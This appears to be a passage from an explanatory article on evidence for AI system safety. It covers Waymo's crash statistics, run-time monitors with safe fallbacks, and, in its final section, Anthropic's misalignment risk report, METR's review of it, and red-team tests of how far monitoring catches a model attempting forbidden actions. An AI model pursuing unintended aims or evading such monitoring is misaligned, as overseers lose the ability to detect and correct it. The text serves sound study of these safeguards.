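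| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The Waymo figures come from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, even for minor contact. The human figures come from police records and estimates of the miles people drive. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

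The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because Waymo's rate covers only its own cars, and the human rate has to be measured the same way. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The average crash in the national records involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

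Waymo's data include about 180 injury crashes, so chance could shift the 82% reduction by only about three points in either direction. The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are similar (0.67 and 0.86), but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reductions are 90% and 65%. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, and the analysis doesn't adjust for the time of day. A study with the insurer Swiss Re added a stricter benchmark, drivers of recent cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

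Waymo's record is strong evidence that the whole system causes fewer injuries on city streets than the driving it replaces, but it doesn't yet cover enough miles to compare deaths separately. It is also far too short to confirm the strictest safety targets. Confirming a target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours, and 271 million miles at 20 miles an hour is less than 14 million hours.

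### Why the record can't credit one method

Waymo sorts the injury crashes by type. These are some of the types:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

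Almost half of the injury crashes avoided were at intersections. Good perception must have contributed, because a car has to detect traffic to avoid it. But Waymo's cars are also designed to keep to the speed limit, and their driving system can't be impaired by alcohol or distracted by a phone. A car with those advantages would crash less than the average human driver even if it perceived the road no better than an attentive person does. Rear-end crashes have fallen much less and now make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. That count includes crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver runs into a Waymo from behind, and a better network may do little to prevent those.

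When a car meets a confusing situation, it can also request information from a remote worker, which Waymo considers part of the reason it could expand safely. The cars' safety record is therefore the combined result of networks, conventional software, sensors, driving rules and human helpers. To credit a safety-specific training method, engineers would need to compare that record with the record of the same cars using a network trained only by good generic methods. The comparison with human drivers doesn't provide this evidence.

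Today's software and vehicles may also differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in an interview with Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo pools all its software and hardware releases because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes for each. It adds that its mileage has grown so fast that recent driving dominates the total. That makes the record more relevant to the current cars, but the pooled data still can't isolate the effect of any single update.

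### How many miles one change would need

A staged rollout could isolate a change. Suppose Waymo gave a new pedestrian detector to a random half of its cars and left the other half as they were, on the same streets and in the same months. If the two halves have $r_1$ and $r_2$ injury crashes per million miles, each must drive about

$$\frac{7.85\,(r_1+r_2)}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

million miles to have an 80% chance of showing a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The difference is squared, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the distance. The next table starts from Waymo's current rate of 0.67 and assumes that the fleet drives five million miles a week. Waymo's own figure is "millions".

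| True reduction in injury crashes | Miles needed, both halves together | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 million | About 6 months |
| 20% | 1.05 billion | 4 years |
| 10% | 4.5 billion | 17 years |

Few changes to a network already in service would halve the total number of injury crashes, and a company would replace the software several times before it could measure a 10% reduction. Engineers can get results sooner by counting more frequent events, such as hard braking or very close passes, but someone then has to show that these events correlate with injuries.

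Simpler safety features have been easier to evaluate because manufacturers sold similar cars with and without them. Waymo cites an estimate that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes. These are about a quarter of all crashes, so by that estimate the feature prevents roughly one crash in eight. The reduction was measured in real crashes, but it shows the effect of the braking system as a whole, not of the method used to train its network.

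Simulation also lets engineers remove one part of a system at a time. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Engineers could repeat such a test with a monitor switched off or a differently trained detector, which they could hardly do with passengers on board. The results would depend on how realistic the simulation is and would cover only the kinds of crash that people have already had.

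### Failures on the freeway

In November 2026 Waymo's cars failed in a way that its crash statistics could not have revealed. On November 5, three of them drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every other market. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

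The freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Waymo. They don't affect the 82% figure, because the analysis excludes freeways and counts only crashes. Waymo had offered freeway rides in California for only a year. It expands in steps, with closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but these steps did not prevent the incidents.

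Similar incidents in May had already led to an earlier restriction and a nationwide pause, and Waymo made corrections before it gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The regulator based its November decision on cars continuing to enter construction zones after those corrections. Field data can be decisive in a case like this without billions of miles, because one recurrence is enough to show that a correction was incomplete, although several weeks without incidents would not have shown that it worked.

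It is hard to draw a lesson about design methods even from this case. A car might enter a closure because its detector missed the cones, because its map was out of date, or because its planning software recognised the closure but still chose the wrong path. Only the first is clearly a fault in a perception network, and the regulator cited the cars' behaviour as its reason without identifying which component failed.

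### Containing a network instead of trusting it

If neither tests nor field records can show that a network is safe enough, engineers can try to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on the network. Winther and Fredriksen call this the "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI". They argue that making the AI itself trustworthy tends to reduce its value. Developers who use only techniques they can fully analyse give up most learned models. If they constrain what a network may learn, they have to think of every necessary rule beforehand and will probably make the rules too cautious. If they check every output against fixed rules, the system will reject an unusual decision even when it is better than a conventional controller's.

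Their alternative is a safety bag, which stops a failure of the AI from putting the system in a dangerous state. In 2021 the standards body ASTM published a practice for aircraft that follows the same idea, called run-time assurance. One such design has an AI controller, a conventional controller that engineers have already verified, and a monitor. The control loop reads the sensors and sends commands many times a minute or a second, and in each cycle the monitor selects the controller for the next cycle. To restrict the AI as little as possible, the monitor checks the state of the equipment instead of the AI's outputs, and switches to the conventional controller only when the equipment gets close to a dangerous state.

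How close is too close depends on how fast things can go wrong. Suppose a chemical reactor becomes dangerous at 200 °C, its temperature can rise by at most 2 °C per second, the monitor checks it once a second, and the conventional controller needs five seconds to stop a rise. The monitor must then switch at

$$200-2\times(1+5)=188\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

The AI can take any action below 188 °C. But if the temperature could rise by 30 °C per second, the monitor would have to switch away from the AI at 20 °C, and the AI would never run the reactor.

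This calculation uses no information about the network's internals, so developers can use any generic method to improve the network. They can even let it keep learning during operation, which Kurd and Kelly thought a designer might have to forbid. The safety-specific engineering goes into the monitor and the fallback. This arrangement avoids much of the conflict between accuracy and assurance seen in the experiments with certified training.

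### Adding AI to a system that already works

Winther and Fredriksen work through two upgrades, which differ in what protects people before the AI arrives.

Some plants have a separate safety function, like the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a reading goes out of range. The safety argument for such a plant has to show that the safety function is good enough and that the control system can't interfere with it. When engineers add an AI controller and a monitor, they have to show that these can't interfere either. Winther and Fredriksen expect no serious difficulty, since engineers could already show this for the old controls. An erratic AI could still cause repeated shutdowns, which the monitor and the old controls are there to prevent. If they fail, the plant loses production but remains safe, so they need much less rigorous evidence than a safety function does.

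In other systems the control logic itself keeps people safe and there is nothing behind it. After the upgrade, the monitor and the old logic have to do that job together, and engineers must support three claims:

- The monitor notices when the system leaves its permitted bounds, and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The old logic can keep the system out of an unsafe state once it has control.
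- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old logic fail at this.

Control theory can help with the first two. One tool is the control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive while the system is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. For the reactor, $h$ could be 200 minus the temperature. The system stays safe as long as $h$ never shrinks faster than in proportion to itself:

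$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha h.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, the temperature may rise up to 5 °C per second at 190 °C but only 1 °C per second at 198 °C, so its rise slows as it approaches 200 °C, and it never passes that limit. Engineers routinely prove claims similar to the third one about safety functions.

The second claim is harder to support than it may look, because the old logic's good record comes from situations that its own control led to. After the upgrade, it takes over only when trouble is near, possibly in states it would never have reached alone, so its past record is not enough to support the claim. Winther and Fredriksen prefer the design with a separate safety function but consider the other design workable in many cases, provided the process changes slowly enough for the switch to happen in time.

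Their case rests on engineering principles and long experience with reactors and railway signals, which turn to "stop" when a fault occurs. They give no figures from systems with a neural network. The argument is still persuasive where it applies, because it concerns components that engineers know how to verify.

### Perception may have no conventional substitute

The reactor's monitor needs only a thermometer, but a car's monitor has to recognise what is on the road, which is the same task designers needed a neural network for. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option and give autonomous driving as an example.

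They do think conventional technology could handle more of a car's safety than people assume. In their view, adaptive cruise control can use AI freely as long as a separate function prevents collisions, perhaps using radar or lidar with simple rules. To keep a car in its lane, they suggest a cable under the road that the car's sensors can follow. The cable would work only on rebuilt roads. Radar and simple rules are more practical, but they cover only part of the danger. The cars that entered the construction closure hit nothing, so a rule against collisions might not have been triggered. To keep them out, a monitor would have had to recognise a closed lane, and to handle the other incident it would have had to interpret what the patrol cars were doing. Such a monitor would probably need its own learned component, which would also make errors. The frequent false alarms of the lidar monitor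 described earlier illustrate the difficulty.

A safe fallback can also be hard to find. A reactor can shut down and a train can stop, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new hazard, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all.

Aviation has dealt with this partly by leaving people in charge. EASA's first guidance on machine learning, which it opened for consultation in 2021, covered only systems that assist a human. Cima and colleagues used as their example a visual traffic detector, which looks for other aircraft in camera images. They examined how to combine its neural network with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs and with conventional tracking software, which follows an object from one image to the next so that a single wrong detection matters less. This contains some of the network's errors, but the tracking software can't follow an aircraft that the network never detects.

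Cima and colleagues mention successful trials of their development process in other aviation projects. These trials are evidence that engineers can carry out the process, not that it prevents accidents. They state explicitly that their report creates no expectation of certification. EASA's detailed specifications are still proposals, so no aircraft approved under them has a record to compare with Waymo's 271 million miles.

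### Low risk for the wrong reason

A system can also have a clean record because it isn't capable of doing much damage. Outside reviewers largely explain the low risk of catastrophe from current language models this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses, among other dangers, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It makes separate claims about what the models can do, what they are inclined to do and what would stop them. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It is less sure of its safeguards, which it judges only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if there were such a misalignment.

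METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

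The reason for the low risk matters because the three parts of the argument multiply:

$$P(\text{catastrophe})=P(\text{able})\times P(\text{tries, if able})\times P(\text{not stopped, if it tries}).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 1%, 10% and 50%, which makes the risk 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and its training and safeguards and everything else stay the same, the risk rises to 2.5%, which is 50 times as high. While the first probability is close to zero, years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence about the other two. A language model whose safety depends on a lack of ability loses that protection as it improves. Waymo's cars, by contrast, cause fewer injuries because they are good at driving, so further progress should make them safer.

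The review by Jurkovic and colleagues is expert judgement rather than a measurement. They describe it as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Developers can learn more about the last factor without waiting for a disaster by having a test model attempt forbidden actions inside a copy of the company's systems. They can then count how many attempts the monitoring catches with and without each safeguard. This isolates the effect of each safeguard, which records from deployed systems can't do, but the results apply only to attempts like the ones the testers thought of.
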